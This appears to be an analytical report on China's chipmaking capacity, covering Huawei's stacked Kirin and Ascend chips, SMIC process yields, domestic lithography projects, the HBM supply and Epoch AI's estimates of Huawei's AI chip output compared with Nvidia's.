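Huawei's other way to raise density is to put one die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The first chip to use it is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei put in its most expensive phones in October 2026. Huawei says density rose by 55% on the same manufacturing process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

Teardowns of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro appeared within days. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes two stacked dies whose copper contacts join directly, without solder. The upper die, which holds most of the computing circuits, appears to be made with SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one with N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and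 the clearance around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

The lower die holds mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. In Huawei's version, the connections are much denser and each core's cache sits directly under the circuits that use it.

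Huawei gets the 55% by counting the transistors on both layers but the area of only one, which gives 238 million per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. (SemiAnalysis gives 113 million for the same process as the 9030 Pro, so Huawei evidently counts differently to begin with.) According to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), each die measures about 121 mm². The chip therefore contains about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² in the Kirin 9030. Huawei's figure falls to 119 million per square millimetre when the area of both layers is counted. Stacking fits more transistors into the same space in the phone and shortens some of the wires, which saves power, but SMIC has to process far more wafer area for each chip.

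### Who made the Ascend 910C

Teardowns of AI chips gave a less flattering result. TechInsights (2025) announced in August of that year that it had finished its first analyses of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined several samples and found processor dies made by TSMC and older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

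Others had found the same. According to a 2025 SemiAnalysis article quoted by TechPowerUp, the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Cs and earlier 910Bs, and "every single one used TSMC dies". SemiAnalysis says Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo.

This corrected earlier reports. When die shots of the 910B came out, Tom's Hardware said SMIC had allegedly made the chip. A die shot mainly shows the layout, which the designer chooses, and Huawei could have sent much the same layout to either foundry. Cross-sections are better evidence of the manufacturer. SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's 7 nm-class cells differ by several nanometres in both height and gate pitch, easily enough to tell them apart under an electron microscope.

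The five chips were not picked at random, and chips from one batch are likely to share a supplier, so they are weaker evidence about other 910Cs than a random sample would be. If half of all 910Cs had contained SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all have had TSMC dies only about 3% of the time. SemiAnalysis claims only that "the vast majority" of 910Cs have TSMC dies. The teardowns do rule out using the 910C's performance as evidence of SMIC's ability, as many people did when the chip came out.

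### Memory chips

Huawei's phones also contain Chinese memory. The 16 GB version of the Mate 80 Pro Max comes with DRAM from either Samsung or CXMT. SemiAnalysis X-rayed a CXMT package from late 2025 to work out the size of the dies, and found it consistent with CXMT's G4 process, which stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. G4 is roughly equal to the generation other makers call 1z.

The Samsung memory in the 12 GB phone is from the next generation, 1a, which has shipped in volume since 2022. CXMT was therefore at least one generation behind Samsung, and further behind the newest DRAM. The same phone model uses both companies' chips, which suggests the difference matters little to the buyer. A phone maker can't replace an N3P processor with an N+3 one as easily.

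The gap is wider in HBM, where Epoch AI puts Chinese products two generations behind. YMTC is probably closer to its foreign rivals, since its flash memory depends less on fine lithography. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts without solder and is also used in the Kirin 9050 Pro. But flash memory runs cool and tolerates defects, so YMTC's experience only partly prepares Chinese companies for stacking hot processors.

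### Whether N+3 suits large AI chips

In March 2026 TechInsights judged N+3 not viable for data-centre AI chips because it expected low yields, partly from the newness of the process.

A teardown can't measure yield directly. Defective dies never reach a shop, so a laboratory that buys ten phones finds ten working processors whether the yield was 90% or 20%. 凤凰网 cites one commentator who suspects a low yield for the finished Kirin 9050 Pro because Huawei puts it only in its top models, but a company might reserve its best chip for expensive phones even if the yield were high.

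The size of the phone chip does allow a rough estimate of the yield of larger chips. If defects fall at random, the yield of a large die equals the yield of a small one raised to the power of the ratio of their areas. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². If 70% of these chips work, as Epoch AI assumes for an earlier Kirin, a die of 800 mm², near the largest that a lithography machine can expose, would yield 13%. If only half of the phone chips work, the larger die would yield 2%.

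TechInsights is probably right about dies of that size, at least by commercial standards, but Huawei doesn't need to make them. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, with its 400 mm² dies, uses N+3 and that one version was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when TechInsights published its doubts. On the same assumptions, 36% or 14% of these dies would be free of defects, and Huawei could still use some of the others by switching off the damaged parts. That is expensive, but possible for a buyer with few alternatives. The objection that the process is new also gets weaker each month, and TechInsights itself wrote of N+3's "rapid maturity" in December.

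N+3 can make AI chips, so "not viable" is too strong. But Huawei has to use smaller dies and accept a chip with about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A teardown of the Ascend 950 would at least show which process it uses.

A teardown would not reveal how many chips SMIC can make or what each one costs. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has come closest on cost by reconstructing the complete set of lithography masks. An engineer could use the masks to estimate how many exposures and etches a wafer needs, and from that the cost of processing it. The cost of a working chip would still depend on the yield.

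A cross-section also doesn't show for certain which factory made a chip. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on the government's instructions, and chips from the two companies may look nearly identical.

The machines used to make a chip are even harder to identify. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they couldn't tell which wavelength of light had printed a layer, even on TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers. People believe SMIC made N+3 without EUV mainly because China lacks EUV machines. Similarly, the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies show that someone in China can bond processors, but the bonding machine could have come from a Chinese toolmaker or from EV Group, an Austrian company whose exports to China are unrestricted.

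## What is reported about China's own lithography machines

Since a finished chip doesn't reveal which machine printed it, most evidence about Chinese lithography machines is second-hand. Journalists quote people close to the projects, nearly always anonymously. Company registers show owners and addresses, government contracts sometimes give a machine's specifications, and researchers publish papers and patents. Companies also show products at trade fairs. According to FACTA's *中国「先端露光装置」のトップランナー／「SMEE（上海微電子装備）」の素顔* (2026), foreign journalists cover SEMICON China in Shanghai, but CSEAC in Wuxi, a fair for Chinese toolmakers, restricts foreign reporters.

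In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told an international group of journalists that China still relied on DUV machines while domestic teams worked on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) also reports Yu's remarks as confirmation of the EUV work. His admission that China still relied on DUV is more credible than a boast would be, because Huawei had just launched new phones and had every reason to make its manufacturing sound advanced.

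Most reports concern three companies. SMEE is the oldest, Yuliangsheng is a newer rival with links to Huawei, and Aishengna is a state-owned company that has reportedly absorbed staff from both.

| Machine | Light | Main evidence | Apparent status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE SSB800 | 365 nm (i-line) | Company statement | In production |
| SMEE SSC800 | 248 nm | Government contract, company statement | In production |
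| SMEE SSA600 | 193 nm, dry | Trade press, which disagrees | Few sales, if any |
| SMEE SSA800 | 193 nm, immersion | Rumours and a deleted post | No known use in a fab |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna's machine | 193 nm, immersion | Unnamed sources, company records | Chipmakers are testing it |
| Shenzhen prototype | 13.5 nm (EUV) | Unnamed sources | Makes light but no known chips |

### SMEE

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build a Chinese DUV machine. Under the 863 Program, a national technology plan, the government asked it for a dry machine using 193 nm light. According to AI Futures Project, SMEE fell well short of that goal, and the government started a second program in 2008.

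In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm machine, then withdrew it because few customers were interested. It had a prototype of its 193 nm machine, the SSA600, in 2011. AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of that machine since then, but Tom's Hardware reports that it was in mass production in May 2025. Low sales seem more likely, since CSET found almost no Chinese share of any lithography market except i-line.

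Chipmakers had little reason to risk using Chinese lithography machines, because ASML's gave them better yields and more wafers per hour. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the domestic machines, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE mostly sold machines for packaging, which needs much coarser patterns than chipmaking. In 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES, and kept the harder work on machines for fabs.

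Rumours about SMEE have often described machines more advanced than its products. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that the company had built a 28 nm immersion machine, but the post soon disappeared. Two years later the Ministry of Science and Technology announced a contract for SMEE's SSC800/10. The "800" led people to think it was the immersion machine, but it was a 248 nm machine. Tom's Hardware gives the price as about 110 million yuan ($16 million), the resolution as 110 nm and the overlay, or alignment error, as 15 nm. Those specifications are better evidence than the rumours of what SMEE could sell, because a paying customer had agreed to them.

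In November 2026, SMEE showed transparent models of the SSC800 and SSB800 at a trade fair in Shanghai. Shanghai Securities News's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) reports the company's claims that domestic suppliers make over 90% of the key parts, that the machines run more than 92% of the time, and that they have processed over 10 million wafers. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) repeats the 90% figure and adds that the machines are moving into volume production.

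A dry machine that prints 150 wafers an hour and runs 92% of the time handles about 1.2 million wafers a year, counting a wafer again each time it comes back for another layer. If SMEE counts the same way, its figure of 10 million equals a year's output from about eight such machines. That would be real progress for a company whose machines fabs once refused to switch on, though its share of world sales could still be tiny. Both models are dry, so the figure isn't evidence of progress on immersion machines.

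China's semiconductor industry association puts the domestic share of lithography purchases at 18% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but the share works out to about 0.5% from CSET's sales data. Most of the 18% consists of machines for packaging and older chips, and the association may be counting the number of machines rather than their value.

### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, was founded in 2021, the year after Huawei lost access to TSMC. AI Futures Project describes it as a Huawei spin-off, reportedly staffed by former Huawei engineers and supported by the Shenzhen government. Huawei denies any affiliation, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). The US put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024. SiCarrier's lithography offshoot, Yuliangsheng, was apparently founded in 2022, but the only source AI Futures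 Project could find for that date was a Baidu page.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC had begun testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine for 28 nm chips and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008. Tom's Hardware reported that Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by the end of 2025, though nobody has confirmed this officially. Tom's Hardware gives this DUV machine the code name Mount Everest, but AI Futures Project, citing the Financial Times, uses that name for an EUV project at SiCarrier.

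On 27 July 2026 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion machines. Its two unnamed sources expected about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The news cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

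Aishengna has no website, but it appears in public records. According to the Straits Times, which carried the Reuters story, it was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Its only shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, both state-owned, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. These records make a link between the two companies very likely. The claim that Aishengna has taken over teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE is less certain, because it comes from a single source.

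Reports also differ on whether the first five machines have arrived. The Information and Reuters expected deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered all five. Li's *China's DUV shock* (2026), published by DIGITIMES the same day, says only that Aishengna was "reportedly coordinating limited production". DIGITIMES's source may have counted the three machines that Yuliangsheng had reportedly placed in fabs earlier, which could explain some of the confusion. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that Huawei was trying it on its own production lines. At least some machines are therefore probably in fabs, but these are trials, and neither the delivery of all five nor regular production has been publicly confirmed.

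Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers in a typical year, and 20 would be about 15%. A more useful comparison is with China's own imports of these machines, which were about 45 a year between 2021 and 2024. Twenty domestic machines could replace nearly half of those imports if they worked equally well.

The new machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, through multi-patterning. Aishengna's source told Reuters that the machine was still far from matching ASML's. At 28 nm, it would protect China's supply of ordinary chips if foreign governments blocked more machines or servicing. AI processors need multi-patterning, which also requires the machine to be very accurate.

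The machine still contains foreign parts. The Financial Times' sources said its projection lenses came from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may therefore be second-hand, and finding enough of them for 20 machines a year would be hard. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that late deliveries kept the 2026 target at about five machines. A Japanese export rule could make the delay permanent.

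### Why industry leaders wanted one national effort

Chinese chip executives have been unusually frank about these weaknesses. In their March 2026 call for consolidation, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and his co-authors said American controls hurt most in design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. They thought the government was spreading its money across too many competing projects.

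Their article described ASML as "merely the integrator" of its suppliers' parts. That understates ASML's role, because it also designs the machine and has decades of data from customers' fabs. But ASML's reliance on suppliers explains why the authors wanted a national effort instead of a bigger grant for SMEE. A company that assembles lithography machines can't succeed if nobody in the country makes a good enough lens, laser or wafer stage.

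The plan included goals for 14 nm and 7 nm by 2030, as well as a domestically controlled production system at 28 nm. AI Futures Project takes the 2030 goals to mean commercial immersion machines for 14 nm but only prototypes for 7 nm.

Tom's Hardware sees Aishengna as the first result of the pressure to consolidate. Aishengna dates from 2023, so if that is right, the pressure began well before the article. Huawei may matter more than any merger. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs, and Li's *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (2026) calls it a central organiser. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that a prototype alone achieved nothing and that someone had to coordinate thousands of suppliers and customers.

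The consolidation is incomplete, since SMEE still promotes its own dry machines and Naura has started developing lithography tools too. Having rival projects protects China if any one design fails, but it leaves each project with less money and less time in a working fab.

### What a production machine has to do

A fab tests a new lithography machine by printing wafers on it and comparing them with wafers from a machine it trusts. Printing fine lines is the easiest ability to demonstrate. The machine must also put each pattern in the right place, work quickly and keep working for months.

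Tom's Hardware gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion machines. SMEE's 248 nm machine has an overlay of 15 nm, which is accurate enough for the coarser layers it is meant for. But the finest lines in a 7 nm process are at most 20 nm wide, so an error of 15 nm would put a line from the second exposure almost on top of its neighbour. Aishengna has not published an overlay figure for its immersion machine, so the claim that the machine can make 7 nm chips cannot be checked.

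Speed and uptime determine how many machines a fab needs:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × 730 hours × uptime / exposures per wafer

A count of machines can mislead because machines differ in speed and uptime. ASML's best immersion machines can print 330 wafers an hour. If they run 90% of the time and each wafer needs 34 exposures, the number ASML once gave for a 7 nm process without EUV, five machines could support about 32,000 wafers a month. If a new Chinese machine printed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, both of which are guesses, five could support 7,500. At that rate, all 25 Chinese machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would do the work of about six from ASML.

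Reliability takes longest to prove. A fault that ruins one wafer in a thousand has a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 wafers and a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000. When a fault does appear, engineers have to work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused it. ASML did this work with the world's best chipmakers, and the TSMC director in charge of EUV described the two companies as "one team". Intel, Samsung and TSMC also invested in ASML to keep the work going. SMIC has less experience, and low yields on its most advanced processes leave it fewer good wafers to learn from.

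SMIC has a strong motive to try the new scanners because it can't buy ASML's newer immersion machines. Chinese fabs must also buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity at home. This rule doesn't guarantee customers for the scanners, contrary to what Tom's Hardware claims, because a fab could meet the target with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still buy every lithography machine from ASML.

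### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the team finished it in early 2025. The machine could generate EUV light but had made no working chips. Tom's Hardware makes the stronger claim that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer.

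The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names and copied parts of ASML's design. Sources told Reuters that building the machine would have been "nearly impossible" without these engineers' expertise. Around 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together, earning bonuses when they succeeded. Some parts came from old ASML machines, some from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and some from Nikon and Canon machines. The mirrors were one of the biggest obstacles.

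The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Both dates look ambitious compared with the industry leaders' goal of only a trial 7 nm line by 2030, although the leaders' plan requires every kind of tool to be domestic.

Reuters' account is believable partly because its claims are modest. Sources who wanted to exaggerate could have claimed finished chips. Chinese media came close to that claim in March 2025, when they reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Yu's remarks in October 2026 did not support that report. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked Reuters for relying on anonymous sources, but Asia Times points out that it did not deny that the laboratory existed.

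Published research gives firmer but narrower evidence. In March 2025 a group led by Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, reported converting 3.42% of a laser's energy into usable EUV light. A Dutch research centre reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019, and Asia Times gives the commercial standard as 5.5%. Lin's group used a solid-state laser, a type that Chinese industry already makes in large numbers, instead of the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's machines. There is no public evidence that Lin works on the Shenzhen machine.

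A laboratory can set an efficiency record without a powerful source, because measuring efficiency takes far fewer shots than running a production machine. The group's laser delivers up to 600 millijoules per pulse. Firing such pulses at 50,000 droplets a second, the rate in ASML's machines, would take 30 kilowatts of laser power and produce about a kilowatt of EUV light before any losses in collecting it.

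Another group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, uses a laser to vaporise tin and an electric discharge to heat it further. Chinese media report that its source produces about 100 watts, compared with almost 600 from ASML's production sources. Sources of this type are hard to make much more powerful. SMEE has also filed a few EUV patents, but a patent can cover an idea that nobody has built.

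### The Langdao Silex light source

The most public Chinese EUV project belongs to Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In October 2026 it showed a prototype light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company's published specifications are an output of over 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, and it claims that 90% of the parts are domestic.

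According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the figures come from Langdao's product page, and the machine at the fair may have been a different model. The figures are at least consistent with each other. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency of more than 2%. At that rate, 1,000 watts of laser power would produce at least 20 watts of EUV light, so 15 watts after some losses is plausible.

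With a 15-watt light source instead of a 250-watt one, ASML's 2018 machine would print only seven or eight wafers an hour. In 100 hours, the longest run Langdao specifies, it would finish about 750 wafers, which is too few even to test reliability properly. Reaching 250 watts at the same efficiency would take a laser of roughly 17 kilowatts and much better protection for the mirrors. Langdao is working on a stronger source, but the first one could be more useful for inspection than for printing wafers.

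Li reports that mass production of the light source is three to five years away and names power and long-term stability as the main problems. The estimate apparently comes from Langdao's staff at the fair, so the several publications that repeat it don't independently confirm it. It doesn't cover a whole lithography machine.

### Publicity or progress

South Korean engineers are sceptical of China's claims of EUV progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told the Korea Herald that China might be advertising its prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to domestic pressure on state-funded projects to show results and secure more money. In Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Ahn also recalls the excitement over a Chinese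 193 nm machine a few years earlier and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He adds that South Korea's Esol could make similar claims about its EUV source for inspection machines, but they would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* examines Xizhi, a machine that the Hangzhou city government announced as a milestone. Xizhi draws circuits directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. Officials say it can draw lines 8 nm wide. However, it works point by point, which makes it much too slow for mass production. CSIS argues that local governments and companies exaggerate such results to win recognition and money from Beijing. It still considers Xizhi a real gain for Chinese research institutes, which could not import comparable machines.

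This explanation fits Langdao and SMEE, which chose to show their products publicly, but it fits the Shenzhen laboratory and Aishengna less well. A government that mainly wanted publicity would be unlikely to give its engineers false names or leave its main lithography company without a website. The unnamed sources may have motives of their own, but the secrecy suggests that China expects these machines to be useful.

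The reports also form a believable sequence. In 2023 an executive said that no fab would switch on a domestic lithography machine, in 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing one, and by mid-2026 a state company was reportedly building a small batch. Wang Dong's *厚度决定速度* (2026) similarly attributes Langdao's quick start to a long chain of earlier work. Progress may have been steady even if much of the reporting is exaggerated.

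The July reports of five 28 nm machines on trial do not refute AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier, that China would have commercial-scale immersion machines in the mid-2030s. The forecast was about machines making 7 nm chips in large commercial quantities, and AI Futures Project had already taken into account Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) overstates the reports' significance by presenting them as an embarrassment for AI Futures Project, which would change its view more if SMIC put many of the 28 nm machines into regular production.

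## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Huawei doesn't publish its output of AI chips, and SMIC keeps its yields secret. Analysts therefore estimate how many chips SMIC could supply dies for, based on its wafer capacity and a guess at its yield, and how many chips the available HBM could supply. Huawei can finish at most the smaller number, minus the chips that fail in packaging. To compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, analysts multiply the number of finished chips by the computing power of each one.

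Epoch AI measures that power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's speed in FP8, a low-precision 8-bit floating-point format that AI models often use, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents. The older Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 natively, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead, which gives about 0.79. The newer chip scores lower mainly because its dies are much smaller.

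Every factor in these calculations is partly a guess, and the errors multiply. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), first assumes that 30% of SMIC's dies work, 75% of packages succeed and half of the advanced wafers go to AI chips. He then tries 10%, 50% and 25% for the same three factors. Neither set is absurd, but the first gives nine times as many chips from the same factory.

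### Processor dies

SMIC probably has enough wafers. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It describes these estimates as conservative, and they exclude the factories that Huawei is building for itself. Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

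Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of 400 mm². If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei needs 2.7 million good dies. SMIC's phone chips suggest a yield of 14% to 36% for dies of that size, so Huawei would need between 4,300 and 11,000 wafers a month. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But the Ascend 950 needs SMIC's newest process, N+3, and much of that capacity may still be used for the older N+2.

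Patel and colleagues go further and say that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for dies as large as the 910C's. About 80 of them fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million, including defective ones. An estimate of millions a year would be reasonable.

Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before the US government found out, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026. They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an earlier model with one die. Yet the 910Cs that laboratories have opened contained only TSMC dies. The forecast and this finding could both be right if SMIC's dies were being stored until memory was available, but no public evidence confirms that such a stockpile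 exists.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

A company that makes good ordinary DRAM can still be poor at HBM, which is much harder to make because each stack contains eight or more thinned dies and one bad layer can ruin it. If each layer has a 95% chance of surviving, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks do.

Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the end of 2024. On 2 December that year, the United States announced controls on HBM and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month. Including earlier deliveries and those from other suppliers, China had about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

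Epoch AI estimates how many of the stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By then, Huawei had finished about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. If a fifth of packages failed, this would have used up 7.6 million stacks. At that failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The estimate depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000.

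Smuggled stacks of high-bandwidth memory add to the total. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they let Huawei keep enough of its own stock to make another 150,000 910Cs, and that in 2026 they would supply about 80,000 Ascend 950s. It calls the estimate highly speculative, because it is based on unexplained revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the price was higher, the same revenue would represent fewer stacks.

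China has been slow to produce its own HBM. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical problems and official pressure to use domestic suppliers had delayed mass production at CXMT. JHICC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, was producing an older generation, HBM2E, on a limited scale. By August, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell uses, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

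Reuters reported in October, in *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), that CXMT then decided to start regular production even though as little as 20% of its HBM3E was usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources also said that CXMT's samples performed more like HBM3, the previous generation, and that limited production would begin within two months.

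Reports of CXMT's wafer capacity can therefore make its HBM output seem larger than it is. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, while Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports a plan for 60,000, a fifth of CXMT's total capacity. At a yield of 25%, 60,000 wafers would provide about as much usable HBM as 21,000 at SK Hynix's yield.

Rising AI chip prices show how scarce HBM has become. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the increase at 60%. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT gave as much memory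 bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At about $37,000, with the B300 still at about $40,000, the 950DT gives only a little over half as much as the B300.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Huawei has responded to the shortage by selling the Ascend 950 with two kinds of memory. Running a language model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one small piece at a time and rereads the model from memory at each step. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs faster memory. Both have the same processor dies, but the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth and probably uses a cheaper memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones.

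Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column below follows from its figures for each chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Phone-type DRAM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
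| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei produces just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share could reach 6%. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has between a seventh and a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's. Only a third of Huawei's chips use foreign HBM, but they provide over two fifths of its total computing power, so the shrinking HBM stockpile is a serious problem for 2027.

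Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million agrees with the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of the total is the 950PR, and the figure for that chip comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. In late November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself but hasn't said who makes it. The draft programme of a February 2027 chip conference includes a paper on a Huawei HBM design, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026), but a company can design an HBM stack and still need another company's DRAM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers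 its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, though both memory makers say they comply with export rules.

Even so, the comparison with Nvidia would barely change. If Huawei finished none of those 240,000 chips in 2026, its output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. The shortfall would affect Huawei's customers much more. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre, which is half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

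### How much more memory would help

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers also want that memory, so Huawei's share falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1% in 2028, when Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

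The 2026 estimate depends heavily on timing. A forecast of 30,000 wafers a month by December is a poor guide to production in March, and Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Adjusting for both reduces the estimate to a quarter of what a simple multiplication would give. If CXMT reached its targets early, Huawei's output would rise quickly, though from a very low level.

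Even smuggling on an enormous scale would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory alone would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

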